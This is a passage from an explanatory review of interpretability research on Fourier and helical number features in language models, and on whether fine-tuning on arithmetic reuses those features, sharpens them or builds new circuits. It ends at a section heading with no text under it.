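# Reuse of pretrained Fourier and helical number features when language models are fine-tuned on arithmetic

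## How language models represent numbers, and what fine-tuning could change

A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. It learns to do arithmetic through training, not from programmed rules, and it represents pieces of text as vectors, which are long lists of numbers. Since 2024, several research groups have found that models trained on ordinary text arrange the vectors for whole numbers periodically. Even numbers lie together along some directions, and numbers with the same last digit lie together along others, much as 3 a.m. and 3 p.m. share a place on a clock face. Researchers call these patterns Fourier features. Training such a model further on sums usually makes it more accurate, but researchers disagree about what changes inside it. The extra training may have left the periodic patterns alone and taught the model to use them better, made them more regular,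 or taught the model a different way to add.

### From text to an answer

A tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, which are pieces from a fixed vocabulary. Short whole numbers usually get one token each, and longer numbers take several. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) gives the single-token ranges for three open models: numbers up to 361 for GPT-J, 557 for Pythia-6.9B and 999 for Llama-3.1-8B. Llama's tokenizer uses groups of up to three digits, so adding two nine-digit numbers is multi-token addition, in which the model has to produce the answer in blocks, with carries between them. Many of the experiments on Fourier features use the simpler case of single-token addition, in which both numbers and their sum have one token each.

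The model then looks up a vector for each token, called its token embedding. In GPT-2-XL, an OpenAI model from 2019 with about 1.5 billion parameters, this vector has 1,600 entries. The lookup table begins as random numbers, so the vectors for 107 and 108 are initially no more related than those for any two words. Any order the number embeddings have later comes from training.

From here the vector passes through a stack of layers, 48 of them in GPT-2-XL. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the vector at each token position as a residual stream: the embedding plus everything that the layers so far have added to it. Layer ℓ makes two additions:

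h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + Attn(ℓ) + MLP(ℓ)

Attn is the output of attention, which carries information from earlier token positions to the current one. Without it, the last position in "Put together 15 and 93. Answer:" would contain no information about 15 or 93. MLP, short for multilayer perceptron, transforms the vector at a single position. After the last layer, a matrix U, the unembedding, turns the final vector into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary. The token with the highest logit is the most probable continuation. Because the final vector is a sum that includes each layer's output, a researcher can multiply U by one layer's output to see which numbers that layer makes more likely, ignoring a rescaling step near the end.

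All the matrices in this process consist of adjustable weights. Pretraining sets them by training the model to predict the next token in a large amount of general text. Fine-tuning continues from those weights on a narrower task, here mostly arithmetic. A model trained from scratch has the same architecture but starts from random weights and sees only the task. Comparing a fine-tuned model with one trained from scratch on the same sums can therefore show what pretraining contributed. Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) made this comparison with GPT-2-XL in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*.

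Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) fine-tunes a model while keeping the original weight matrix W frozen. It trains only a correction to W, which is the product of two thin matrices. A rank-8 correction to a 1,600 by 1,600 matrix has 25,600 trainable parameters, compared with about 2.6 million weights in the full matrix. *LoRA* (2021), which introduced the method, reports that it can reduce the number of trainable parameters for GPT-3 by a factor of 10,000. If LoRA is applied only to the inner layers, it cannot alter the token embeddings, so any change in the number features must come from what the layers add afterwards.

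### Periods, frequencies and harmonics

Suppose one entry of the embedding vector is +1 for even numbers and −1 for odd ones. The entry repeats every two steps, so its period T is 2 and its frequency, the number of cycles per step, is 1/2. An entry that follows cos(2πn/10) for the number n has period 10 and frequency 1/10, so it takes the same value at 8, 18 and 108. Together with a second entry that follows sin(2πn/10), it places each number on a circle at an angle of 36n degrees, so numbers with the same last digit land on the same point.

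Real embeddings mix many such patterns over hundreds of entries, and the discrete Fourier transform sorts them out. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, apply it to the embeddings e(0), e(1), …, e(N−1) of the first N whole numbers:

F(ν) = (1/√N) · Σ e(n) · exp(−2πiνn), with n running from 0 to N−1

They compute this at the frequencies ν = k/N, for k = 0, …, N−1, summing over the numbers n separately for each entry of the vector. The factor exp(−2πiνn) combines a cosine and a sine at frequency ν. If an entry rises and falls in step with this wave, the products add up, and otherwise they cancel. For example, suppose N = 1,000 and an entry is +1 on even numbers and −1 on odd ones. At ν = 1/2 the factor has the same values, so every product is +1 and F is 1,000/√1,000, or about 31.6. At all other frequencies the sum is exactly zero. The power at ν is the sum of |F|² over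 all entries of the vector. A Fourier spike at period T is a peak in this power at ν = 1/T that stands out from the neighbouring frequencies.

GPT-2-XL has single tokens for numbers up to 520, and in Zhou and colleagues' numbering, the k-th Fourier component has frequency k/520 and period 520/k. Components 52, 104 and 260 therefore have periods 10, 5 and 2. Zhou and colleagues count components from k = 50 upward as high-frequency, which means those with periods of 10.4 or less. This group includes the periods that bear on the last digit and excludes the long, slow waves. They also run the transform on the logits, which likewise have one value for each number.

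One of the strong components in their spectra is k = 208, which has a period of 2.5 and a frequency of 2/5. On whole numbers, this wave first repeats after five steps, when it has completed two cycles. Its cosine takes the values 1, −0.81, 0.31, 0.31 and −0.81 at the numbers 0 to 4. The ordinary period-5 cosine takes the same values in the order 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. On whole numbers, both waves depend only on n mod 5, the remainder after dividing n by 5.

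Any pattern that depends only on a number's remainder modulo 5 is a combination of a constant and waves at frequencies 1/5, 2/5, 3/5 and 4/5, the harmonics of period 5. (For real-valued embeddings, 3/5 and 4/5 mirror 2/5 and 1/5 and add no information.) A smooth pattern may need only 1/5, but an abrupt one, such as 1 for multiples of 5 and 0 for all other numbers, also needs 2/5. A peak at period 2.5 therefore carries information about the remainder modulo 5, as does a peak at period 5. Similarly, periods 5 and 2 are harmonics of period 10, at frequencies 2/10 and 5/10. Fu and colleagues sum the power at all the harmonics of T, from 1/T to (T−1)/T, to get Φ(T), which measures how far apart the average vectors of the remainder classes lie.

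### Adding 15 and 93 by remainders

These periods are useful because the remainders of two numbers determine the remainder of their sum. In 15 + 93, the running example of Zhou and colleagues, both numbers are odd, so the sum is even. On division by 5, 15 leaves 0 and 93 leaves 3, so the sum leaves 3. A number that leaves 3 must end in 3 or 8, and the sum is even, so its last digit is 8. This method finds the last digit without adding the tens.

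That leaves 98, 108, 118 and every other number ending in 8. These are ten apart, so an estimate that is off by less than 5 is enough to identify the right one. Rounding 93 down to 90 gives an estimate of 105, and the nearest number ending in 8 is 108.

Each of the ten digits has a unique pair of remainders modulo 2 and 5, because 2 and 5 have no common factor. This is a special case of the Chinese remainder theorem. Zhou and colleagues call computing remainders "classification" and estimating size "approximation".

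The same calculation also works as a sum of waves over the possible answers. A period-2 wave peaks at every even number, and a period-5 wave can peak at 98, 103, 108, 113 and so on. Their sum is highest where the peaks coincide, at 98, 108 and 118, and adding a slower wave that peaks at 108 makes 108 the highest of these. The slow wave alone could hardly distinguish 108 from 109. With a period of 520, it drops by less than a hundredth of a percent of its height between them, so a slight error in its position would change the answer. The period-2 wave separates the two numbers clearly because it falls from peak to trough over the same step.

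### The number helix

Remainders discard size, and a model that adds needs both. Kantamneni and Tegmark, who found number vectors in three pretrained models to be periodic and roughly linear at once, proposed a single formula for the two properties. For a number a, the residual-stream vector at its position is approximately

h(a) = C · B(a)

where B(a) is the list

[a, cos(2πa/2), sin(2πa/2), cos(2πa/5), sin(2πa/5), cos(2πa/10), sin(2πa/10), cos(2πa/100), sin(2πa/100)]

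The nine entries of B(a) are a linear term and a cosine and sine for each of the periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. The sine for period 2 is zero at every whole number, so only eight entries vary. The matrix C maps these values into the model's much larger space, and each column of C is the direction along which the model's vectors vary with the corresponding term. With one period, the formula describes an ordinary helix, in which a point circles as it climbs. With four periods, four circles share the same linear term, so the shape can't be drawn, and "helix" is just a convenient name for it.

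To find C, Kantamneni and Tegmark used principal component analysis to reduce the vectors to the 100 directions of greatest variation, then fit the coefficients by linear regression and mapped the result back to the original space. They took the periods 2, 5 and 10 from peaks in the spectrum. The period 100 was partly a judgement call, because its component is large but they were wary of low-frequency components, so they also relied on the fact that people count in tens.

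On each circle, adding two numbers means adding their angles. For the running example:

| Number | Linear term | Period 2 | Period 5 | Period 10 | Period 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 15 | 180° | 0° | 180° | 54° |
| 93 | 93 | 180° | 216° | 108° | 334.8° |
| 108 | 108 | 0° | 216° | 288° | 28.8° |

In every column, the first two rows add up to the last after subtracting any full turns of 360°. On the period-100 circle, 108 and 8 share the same point, and only the linear term separates them. The formula describes where the vectors lie, but showing that a given model adds by combining angles requires a different kind of evidence.

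### Probes, the logit lens and patching

A mod-T probe tests whether the remainder is there for the taking. Fu and colleagues train a linear classifier (logistic regression with T possible outputs) to predict n mod T from the embedding e(n), and score it on numbers outside its training set. Guessing gets half of all parities right but only a tenth of all last digits, so they convert accuracy into Cohen's kappa:

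κ = (accuracy − 1/T) / (1 − 1/T)

A κ of 0 is chance and 100% is perfect classification, so an accuracy of 55% gives a κ of 10% when T is 2 and 50% when T is 10. Where the probe succeeds, the residue classes (groups of numbers with the same remainder) are linearly separable. This is a stronger property than a Fourier spike, which requires only that the class averages differ. The classes can still overlap if individual numbers scatter widely around those averages.

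*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) uses a closely related probe, the Fourier probe, which predicts the values of sin(2πn/T) and cos(2πn/T) instead of a class. Plotting the two predictions as coordinates in a plane shows how nearly the numbers fall on a circle.

The logit lens reads a model's answer partway through the computation. It multiplies the residual stream after an intermediate layer by the unembedding U, as though that layer were the last. If the highest logit belongs to 105 after one layer and to 108 ten layers later, the model has moved closer to the answer between those layers. A meaningless reading is only weak evidence that the answer is absent, since the residual stream may encode it in a form that U cannot yet decode.

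Probes and the lens only observe a model, which may carry information it never uses. Activation patching intervenes by overwriting some internal values during one run with values saved from a run on a different input, and then observing the output (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024, *How to use and interpret activation patching*). In an example from *PatchLens* (2026), the first run is on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and the second is on "The Colosseum is in". If copying a vector from the first run into the second shifts the answer from Rome towards Paris, that vector was enough to produce the shift.

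One could save the vector at 15 while the model computes 15 + 93, insert it at the same place during 20 + 93, and measure how much the logit for 108 rises. Kantamneni and Tegmark instead insert the vector that the helix formula predicts for 15. If the logit for 108 still rises, the formula captures the information the model uses to add.

The saved values can also come from another model. Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, introduced cross-model patching to move activations from a fine-tuned model into the original. Of all these methods, it bears most directly on what fine-tuning changed, but it assumes that the two models still encode information similarly enough for patching to work.

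### What fine-tuning could do to the features

Jain, Kirk and Lubana (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, asked whether fine-tuning creates new capabilities or modulates ones that the model already has. They concluded from controlled experiments that it rarely alters the underlying capabilities and typically adds a thin "wrapper" on top. For arithmetic, this suggests that the pretrained model already has usable circles for periods 2, 5 and 10, and that the fine-tuned model reuses them unchanged. Fine-tuning would then teach the model something else, such as answering a question with a bare number instead of continuing with prose.

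Sharpening is a less conservative possibility. In a pretrained model the numbers that share a remainder may form a smear where the formula has a point, and fine-tuning could pull them together. Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, spell out the ideal. On the plane for period T, the value v belongs at

u(v) = (cos(2πv/T), sin(2πv/T))

up to a rotation, a reflection and a change of scale. They measure the fit with R², the share of the variation that the ideal circle accounts for. Fine-tuning sharpens a feature when R² goes up at a period that was already present.

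Prakash and colleagues found that fine-tuning can reuse existing mechanisms other than number features. Llama-7B and versions of it fine-tuned on arithmetic use largely the same attention heads to track which object is in which box, and most of the improvement after fine-tuning comes from these heads performing one step better. The fine-tuned versions also use additional heads, so fine-tuning did more than enhance the existing mechanism.

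Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, doubt that such results generalise. They argue that earlier studies often chose tasks the pretrained model could already do, so fine-tuning could do little except enhance what was already there. On mathematical tasks where the models began with low accuracy, they found that fine-tuning kept most components of the circuit (the set of components and connections that carries out a task) but substantially changed the connections among them. The strongest interpretation of this finding is that fine-tuning could produce a new algorithm for addition.

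These answers lead to different expectations for the same measurements:

| Answer | Features before fine-tuning | Features after fine-tuning | Patching between the two models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuse without change | Spikes, separable residue classes and circles at periods 2, 5 and 10 | Same periods, with κ and R² about where they were | Number vectors from the original serve the fine-tuned model equally well |
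| Sharpening | Same periods, looser circles | No new periods; κ and R² rise at the old ones | The cleaner circles alone raise the original model's accuracy |
| New algorithm | Missing, or present but not yet part of the later method | New periods, or old ones that the model no longer needs, or old ones under new connections | The circles alone bring little; the gain travels with other parts of the model |

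The change in the last row is hard to detect from the features alone. A new algorithm could use the old circles, so the features would look the same before and after fine-tuning even though the computation had changed. Unchanged features are therefore good evidence that the representation survived fine-tuning, but much weaker evidence that the method of adding did. Sharpening is similarly hard to confirm, because circles may well become cleaner as a side effect of some other improvement. This is why the patching column requires more than a rise in R².

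Clear circles in a fine-tuned model are very little evidence on their own, because every row of the table allows for them. Distinguishing the rows also requires the same measurement on the same model before fine-tuning, and an intervention. The model trained from scratch tests whether the task alone would have produced the features. If training on sums alone never produces features with periods 2, 5 and 10, a fine-tuned model that has them almost certainly inherited them. If it sometimes does, fine-tuning could have partly produced the features, and inheritance has to be shown in each case.

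## The case for reuse: what a GPT-2 model fine-tuned on addition does

On the reuse view, a language model learns number features during pretraining and learns to add with them during fine-tuning. Zhou and colleagues made the first detailed case for this view in a NeurIPS 2024 paper. They analyzed a GPT-2-XL model they had fine-tuned on addition and found that it adds using waves with the same periods as those in its number embeddings.

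The case for reuse involves two claims, that the fine-tuned model adds by combining an estimate of size with remainders and that the features it uses for this come from pretraining. The evidence for the first claim is much more direct than the evidence for the second.

### Training GPT-2-XL to add

Each problem in the dataset adds two whole numbers from 0 to 260, so every sum is a single token. Zhou and colleagues worded each problem with one of five templates, chosen at random. The templates begin "Put together" (as in "Put together 15 and 93"), "Total of", "Add together", "Calculate" and "What is the sum of". They shuffled the problems and used 27,400 for training, 3,420 for validation and 3,420 for testing.

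These numbers add up to 34,240, close to the 34,191 different pairs of numbers from 0 to 260 when order does not count. Each pair therefore probably occurs only once, and a model tested on 15 + 93 probably did not train on 93 + 15. In the June 2024 preprint, Zhou and colleagues described generating several phrasings of each pair, which could have put the same sum in both the training and test sets. They corrected the description in the published version to one phrasing per pair.

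Fine-tuning ran for 50 epochs, or passes through the training set, in batches of 16 problems. The learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment to the weights, fell steadily from 0.00001 to zero. Training took less than ten hours on one graphics card. Afterwards the model answered 99.74% of the 3,420 test problems correctly, missing about nine.

A table of memorised sums could not produce this result on new pairs. However, four-fifths of all pairs are in the training set, so nearly every test problem has close neighbours there, such as 15 + 92 and 16 + 93 for the running example. A model could get close to the right answer by interpolating between these neighbours, but it needs a more precise method to get the exact answer almost every time. The rest of the study is about that method.

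### How 108 emerges

Zhou and colleagues use the logit lens to read the model's best guess after each of the 48 layers. Between layers 20 and 30, the guess is seldom right but often within 10 of the right answer, and the exact answer comes later. They contrast this with factual recall, citing earlier research that found a specific MLP layer mapping a country directly to its capital. If the model looked up 108 in the same way, the answer should appear at some layer without near misses before it.

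Zhou and colleagues also multiplied U by the output of each attention and MLP layer separately. For 15 + 93, the MLP in layer 33 raises the logits of all even numbers. The MLP in layer 45 raises those of numbers with the same last digit as 108, and attention in layer 40 raises those of numbers with the same remainders as 108 modulo 5 and modulo 10. Nearly all the attention layers produce a repeating pattern like these. Most MLP layers also give higher logits to numbers close to 108, whatever their last digit.

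In the Fourier transform of these logits, only a few of the 211 high-frequency components (k = 50 to k = 260) are large. The largest has period 2 in the MLP of layer 33, while periods 5 and 10 dominate in the attention output of layer 40. When Zhou and colleagues averaged the spectra over all the test problems and the last 15 layers, both the MLP and attention layers had peaks at periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10. Only the MLP layers also had strong low-frequency components.

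For the running example, Zhou and colleagues kept only the five largest of the 260 Fourier components of the final logits, converted each one back into a score for every number, and added the scores. The sum peaks at 108, the correct answer, so these five components are enough to identify it. This is consistent with the earlier arithmetic, with its peaks at 98, 108 and 118.

A peak in these spectra is weak evidence of a calculation. GPT-2 models use the same matrix for the token embeddings and for U, and the rows of that matrix for numbers already vary with periods 2, 2.5, 5 and 10. Multiplying U by almost any vector will therefore tend to give logits with peaks at those periods in their spectrum, even if the layer that produced the vector computed nothing about the sum. It matters more where the wave is highest. A period-2 wave can peak at the even numbers or at the odd ones, and it helps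 with 15 + 93 only if it peaks at the even ones, because the answer is 108.

The waves peak in the right places in the example, and Zhou and colleagues tested the period-2 wave across many problems. They let every attention and MLP layer contribute only its period-2 wave to the number logits, and the model's predictions had the right parity 99.59% of the time. When they kept only the wave with period 520, the model missed the exact answer about 96.5% of the time, and its predictions formed a bell-shaped curve around the correct answer.

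### Removing waves by projection

To test whether the model depends on the waves its layers add to the logits, Zhou and colleagues built filters that remove a chosen group of waves from a layer's output while changing the output as little as possible.

Let x be the output of one attention or MLP layer, a vector with 1,600 entries. Multiplying x by U gives one logit for each number from 0 to 520. Multiplying those logits by a matrix F gives the strength of every wave in them, with one row of F for each sine and one for each cosine. A third matrix, B, has ones on its diagonal for the waves to be removed and zeros everywhere else. The filter replaces x with the vector y that

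minimises ‖x − y‖² subject to B · F · U · y = 0

In other words, y is the nearest vector to x whose logits contain none of the unwanted waves.

With a single unwanted wave, the solution is easy to write down. The matching row of F · U is a vector w, and the strength of the wave in the logits is the dot product w·x. The filter subtracts the part of x that points along w:

y = x − (w·x / w·w) · w

Suppose, in two dimensions, that w = (3, 4) and x = (2, 1). Then w·x is 10 and w·w is 25, so the filter subtracts 0.4 times w from x and leaves y = (0.8, −0.6). The dot product of w and y is 2.4 − 2.4 = 0, so the filter has removed the wave, and it leaves the part of x at right angles to w unchanged.

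To remove many waves, the filter subtracts the part of x that lies in the span of their vectors w. The result is the orthogonal projection y = N · Nᵀ · x, where the columns of N are perpendicular unit vectors that span all the vectors satisfying the condition. The filters leave the constant component alone because adding the same amount to every logit does not change which number ranks highest.

A high-pass filter removes the slow waves, those with k below 50 and periods longer than 10.4, and a low-pass filter removes the fast ones. The low-pass filter imposes more conditions on the vector, which matters when comparing the damage the two filters do. Removing the 49 slow waves, each with a sine and a cosine, imposes 98 conditions on the vector's 1,600 entries. Removing the 211 fast waves imposes 421 rather than 422, because the period-2 sine is zero at every whole number and needs no condition.

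### What the model loses

Zhou and colleagues applied the filters to the outputs of all the attention layers, all the MLP layers or both, and tested the fine-tuned model again. Without a filter, its accuracy was 99.74% and its validation loss was 0.0073. (The loss is a measure of how little probability the model gives to the right answers, so lower is better.)

| Layers filtered | Accuracy without slow waves | Loss without slow waves | Accuracy without fast waves | Loss without fast waves |
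|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention only | 99.12% | 0.0352 | 78.36% | 0.5943 |
| MLP only | 35.89% | 2.1399 | 98.10% | 0.1213 |
| Attention and MLP | 5.94% | 4.0842 | 27.08% | 1.8598 |

The model relies heavily on the low-frequency Fourier components in its MLP layers. When these are filtered out, it gets nearly two-thirds of the sums wrong, although the filter removes at most 98 of 1,600 dimensions. The number of dimensions removed cannot explain this loss, because filtering out the high-frequency components from the same layers removes far more dimensions and lowers accuracy by less than two percentage points.

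The comparison is less clean for attention, because the filter that does more damage also removes more dimensions. Removing the fast waves raises the number of errors on the test set from about nine to about 740, while removing the slow ones raises it to about 30. The larger number of dimensions could explain some of that gap, but it is unlikely to explain most of it, because the MLP layers lost equally many dimensions with little effect. Removing 421 random directions from the attention outputs would have been a useful control.

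The errors are stronger evidence than the accuracies. Without the slow waves in the MLP layers, the model's wrong answers differ from the right ones by multiples of 10, such as 10, 50 or 100. For 15 + 93, it might answer 98 or 158, which have the right last digit but the wrong size. Without the fast waves in attention, the wrong answers are all less than 6 away from the right ones, so the model might answer 106 or 111. These patterns are what one would expect if the model had lost only its estimate of size in the first case and only the last digit in the second. General damage to the network would be unlikely to produce them.

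The last row of the table shows that the division of labour between attention and MLP layers is not strict. If the two kinds of layer contributed independently, removing the fast waves from both should lower accuracy by about 23 percentage points, the sum of the separate losses, but it lowers accuracy by nearly 73. The MLP layers evidently carry enough information about remainders to make up for much of what attention has lost, and vice versa. Similarly, removing the slow waves from attention has little effect as long as the MLP layers have them, but when the MLP layers do not, removing them from attention as well lowers accuracy from 35.89% to 5.94%.

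Zhou and colleagues wrote in the preprint that the MLP layers "alone" mainly do the approximation. The published version adds that attention also contributes, which fits the table better. One sentence in the preprint also swaps the roles of the frequencies, attributing the estimate of size to the high frequencies and the remainders to the low ones. The published version corrects this, and the ablations clearly support the correction.

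The experiment is limited because its filters remove whole bands of waves. The low-pass filter removes every wave from k = 50 upward, not only those with periods 2, 2.5, 5 and 10. The argument that the model relies on these particular periods therefore combines the ablation with the spectra. The ablation shows that the fast waves matter as a group, and the spectra show that most of the prominent fast waves have these periods. The inference is reasonable, but it would be stronger if removing only those four waves had done about as much damage as removing all 211.

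Zhou and colleagues repeated the spectral analysis on problems in reverse Polish notation, in which the operator follows the numbers, as in "15,93+". The peaks were again at periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10, so they do not depend on the English templates.

### Multiplication with the same periods

If the periodic features are a general way of representing numbers, they should also appear in other arithmetic tasks. To test this, Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2-XL on multiplication. The factors again ranged from 0 to 260, and the products went up to 10,000 because a limit of 520 would have left too few problems. After 25 epochs at a higher learning rate than for addition, the model reached 74.58% validation accuracy.

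Both attention and MLP layers had peaks at periods of about 2, 2.5, 3.3, 5 and 10. The period of about 3.3, which corresponds to a frequency of 3/10, is new and completes the set of harmonics of period 10. With all five, a model can build any pattern over the ten possible last digits, including one with a high value for a single digit and the same lower value for the other nine.

The last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the factors, so remainders are as useful in multiplication as in addition. But if the model uses the circles to multiply, it must calculate differently, because adding the factors' angles gives the angle of their sum. On the period-10 circle, for instance, 3 and 4 are at 108° and 144°. These angles add up to 252°, the position of 7, but the product of 3 and 4 ends in 2, which is at 72°.

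This makes the multiplication result interesting for the dispute about fine-tuning, since it suggests that the same features could serve two different algorithms. The evidence is weaker than for addition, because Zhou and colleagues report the spectra for multiplication but no filtering experiment, and the caution about U applies here too. The model also got a quarter of the problems wrong, so its method may use the remainders only partly.

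More recent evidence from errors is mixed on whether other models multiply in a similar way. *Close enough?* (Bolton, Tilaye and Day, 2026) tested five small open models on 16,991 multiplication problems without fine-tuning them. Qwen3.5-2B got 3,542 tens digits wrong, and 92.7% of those had the same parity as the correct digit. Chance would give 44.4%, because four of the nine possible wrong digits share the correct digit's parity. Its wrong answers differed from the correct product by only 1.1% on average. These errors are what one would expect if the model's period-2 wave, which tracks parity, and its slow waves, which track approximate size, were reliable but its representation of the exact digit was weaker.

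Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-4-E2B, however, preserved parity no more often than expected by chance. They solved only 25.0% and 28.8% of the problems, so they may have been close to guessing on the harder ones. The smaller Qwen3.5-0.8B doesn't fit a simple link between accuracy and parity. It was more accurate than the 2B model, at 60.8% against 56.4%, but preserved parity in only 69.5% of its wrong tens digits. Bolton and colleagues did not examine the models' internals, so the link with Fourier features is a hypothesis.

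### GPT-J and Phi-2 without fine-tuning

If the reuse view is right, models should already have these periods in their calculations before they are fine-tuned on addition. Zhou and colleagues looked for the periods in two other open models, GPT-J with 6 billion parameters and Phi-2 with 2.7 billion. Neither model could do the task when given only the question, so the researchers put four solved examples in the prompt and left the weights unchanged.

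The logits from the last 15 layers of GPT-J and Phi-2 had peaks at periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10, as in the fine-tuned GPT-2-XL. Multiples of 10 made up 93% of GPT-J's errors and 73% of Phi-2's, compared with about 10% if errors were spread evenly over all distances. Zhou and colleagues then tested three closed models without giving them solved examples. They could see only these models' answers. All the errors of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were multiples of 10, as were 87% of the errors of Google's PaLM-2.

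These errors resemble those of the fine-tuned GPT-2-XL after the slow waves were removed from its MLP layers: the last digit is right, but the size is wrong. The prompted models may use the same method with a less reliable estimate of size.

But the error pattern fits other methods too. A child who adds in columns and forgets to carry will answer 32 for 17 + 25, which is off by 10. Any method that works out the last digit separately tends to make such errors. The spectra favour the Fourier explanation, but Zhou and colleagues did not apply their filters to GPT-J or Phi-2, so they did not show that either model depends on the waves. Kantamneni and Tegmark, who later studied GPT-J in much more detail, describe these results on larger models as preliminary.

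They also found a different role for attention in GPT-J, where attention heads mainly move information about the two operands to the last position and the MLP layers contribute most of the direct effect on the answer's logits. In the fine-tuned GPT-2-XL, attention itself contributes much of the remainder signal. This difference could come from fine-tuning, the choice of model, or the methods, since one group filtered frequencies and the other patched activations.

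### From use to inheritance

To support the claim that the fine-tuned model inherited its features, Zhou and colleagues computed the spectrum of GPT-2-XL's pretrained number embeddings. The largest high-frequency components had periods 2, 2.5, 5 and 10, the same as in the fine-tuned model's logits. Similar peaks appear in the embeddings of Phi-2 and of RoBERTa, an older model trained to fill in missing words. None of these models needed training on a set of addition problems to acquire the peaks. Zhou and colleagues also report that a GPT-2-XL trained from scratch on the same addition problems lacked them, and that a smaller GPT-2 with randomly initialized inner layers learned to add perfectly when given pretrained embeddings.

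Together, these results are good evidence that fine-tuning used features the model already had, but weaker evidence that the model already had a method for adding. The experiment with random inner layers points the other way, since those layers had no earlier method to reuse and had to learn one during training on sums. Pretraining may have given GPT-2-XL both the number features and a working method for adding, or only the features.

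Comparing the same model before and after fine-tuning could tell these possibilities apart, but the paper does this only for the embeddings, in two plots that show the spectra of the pretrained and fine-tuned GPT-2-XL side by side. Zhou and colleagues don't measure how far the embeddings moved, and they analyzed layers, waves and filters in detail only in the fine-tuned model. Similar spectra also don't guarantee that either version has usable remainders. Fu and colleagues, a group that includes Zhou and all three coauthors, later called inferring usable remainders from spectra "unreliable" and named the 2024 paper as an example.

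In *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026) come closest to showing how GPT-2-XL calculates before fine-tuning. They gave the original model prompts such as "Please calculate 306 + 136 =", with no solved examples. It got 8% of 500 sums right when the numbers and answers went up to 99, and none of 500 larger sums with answers up to 520.

Baeumel and colleagues also used the logit lens and found that the untuned model's best numerical guess moves closer to the size of the right answer in the middle and later layers, then moves away again in the last layers. The fine-tuned model instead refines its estimate until it reaches the answer. In GPT-2-XL, the guesses after attention layers and after MLP layers look very similar. They differ clearly in GPT-NeoX-20B, a larger model that solved 97% of the small sums and 79% of the large ones. There, attention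 brings in the operands and the MLP layers put the answer together. Baeumel and colleagues suspect that GPT-2-XL lacks this division of labour.

If they are right, fine-tuning on addition reorganised what the layers do, as well as teaching the model to answer in the right format. The comparison is loose, however, because Baeumel and colleagues divide the work into carrying operands and assembling the answer, while Zhou and colleagues divide it by frequency, and a model could have one division without the other. A score near zero without examples is also hard to interpret, because GPT-J failed in that setting too and did much better with four examples in the prompt. The original GPT-2-XL may have had some ability to add that did not show without examples.

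Applying the filters to the original GPT-2-XL, with solved examples in the prompt, could have shown whether its few correct answers already depended on fast waves in attention and slow waves in the MLP layers. In 2026, Todd and colleagues made the first comparison of a model's periodic features before and after fine-tuning, using Llama-3.1-8B.

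## The case for new circuits: how fine-tuning changes the connections

A model could keep its number features and still learn to add in a new way. The circles for 15 and 93 are only inputs, which the layers still have to combine into 108. If the pretrained model has no way to do this, fine-tuning has to build one, even if the circles are regular. GPT-2-XL may be such a model, since before fine-tuning it had clear Fourier spikes but could hardly add without solved examples.

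On this view, the important changes are in the circuit. Its components, or nodes, are mainly attention heads and MLP layers, and a connection, or edge, runs from one component to a later one through the residual stream. Pythia-1.4B, an open model with 24 layers, has 384 attention heads and 24 MLP layers. These components form nearly 80,000 pairs in different layers, and each pair is a possible edge. An edge matters when the later component responds to the directions in which the earlier one writes, so training can create or remove an edge by changing the weights at either end.

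### Circuits before and after training on mathematics

The main evidence for new circuits comes from Wang and colleagues. They fine-tuned Pythia-1.4B on five kinds of problem, using 80% of each dataset for training and the rest for measuring accuracy and finding circuits. They also compared it with GPT-Neo-2.7B and OPT-6.7B on addition and subtraction. Pythia-1.4B improved greatly on every task:

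| Task | Problems | Accuracy before | After full fine-tuning | After LoRA, rank 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition and subtraction within 100 | 5,000 | 46.9% | 96.8% | 97.4% |
| Addition and subtraction within 300 | 5,000 | 18.3% | 79.2% | 80.5% |
| Addition and subtraction within 500 | 5,000 | 9.9% | 63.6% | 69.7% |
| Multiplication and division | 2,000 | 39.75% | 95.75% | 96.25% |
| Continuing number sequences | 5,000 | 15.7% | 91.5% | 92.7% |
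| Least common multiples | 2,500 | 18.8% | 91.4% | 92.8% |
| Values of linear functions | 5,000 | 32.0% | 100% | 98.6% |

To find the circuits, Wang and colleagues used edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), which Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) introduced in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*. The method runs the model on a clean problem and a corrupted one, such as 12 + 7 and 12 − 7, and gives each edge the score

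| (e_corr − e_clean) · (1/m) Σ ∇L(e_k) |, with k running from 1 to m

Here e_clean and e_corr are the activations on the edge in the two runs, and the e_k are m steps on the path between them. The gradient ∇L measures how strongly the loss responds to a small change at each step. An edge scores highly if its activation differs between the problems and the output is sensitive to that difference. The score estimates the effect of patching the edge, which avoids patching tens of thousands of edges one by one. Wang and colleagues used five steps and kept the top 5% of edges as the circuit.

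They then checked faithfulness, the percentage of the full model's performance that the circuit reproduces on its own. It exceeded 80% on most tasks before and during fine-tuning. Addition and subtraction started lower, at 77.52%. But if a model gets most problems wrong, a faithful circuit reproduces mostly wrong answers, so these figures don't show that the pretrained model had a working method.

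Wang and colleagues extracted a circuit at each of eleven checkpoints and counted the nodes and edges that changed between consecutive checkpoints. They divided the average number of changed nodes by the number of nodes in the initial circuit, and did the same for edges. On the addition and subtraction, sequence, and least common multiple tasks, this rate was two to three times as high for edges as for nodes. Fewer nodes and edges changed as accuracy rose. Between the first circuit and the last, most of the added and deleted edges were in the middle layers, and the early layers changed little. The pattern was the same with full fine-tuning as with LoRA, and it also held in the two larger models. Wang and colleagues describe the result as a new circuit.

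### How far to trust the edge counts

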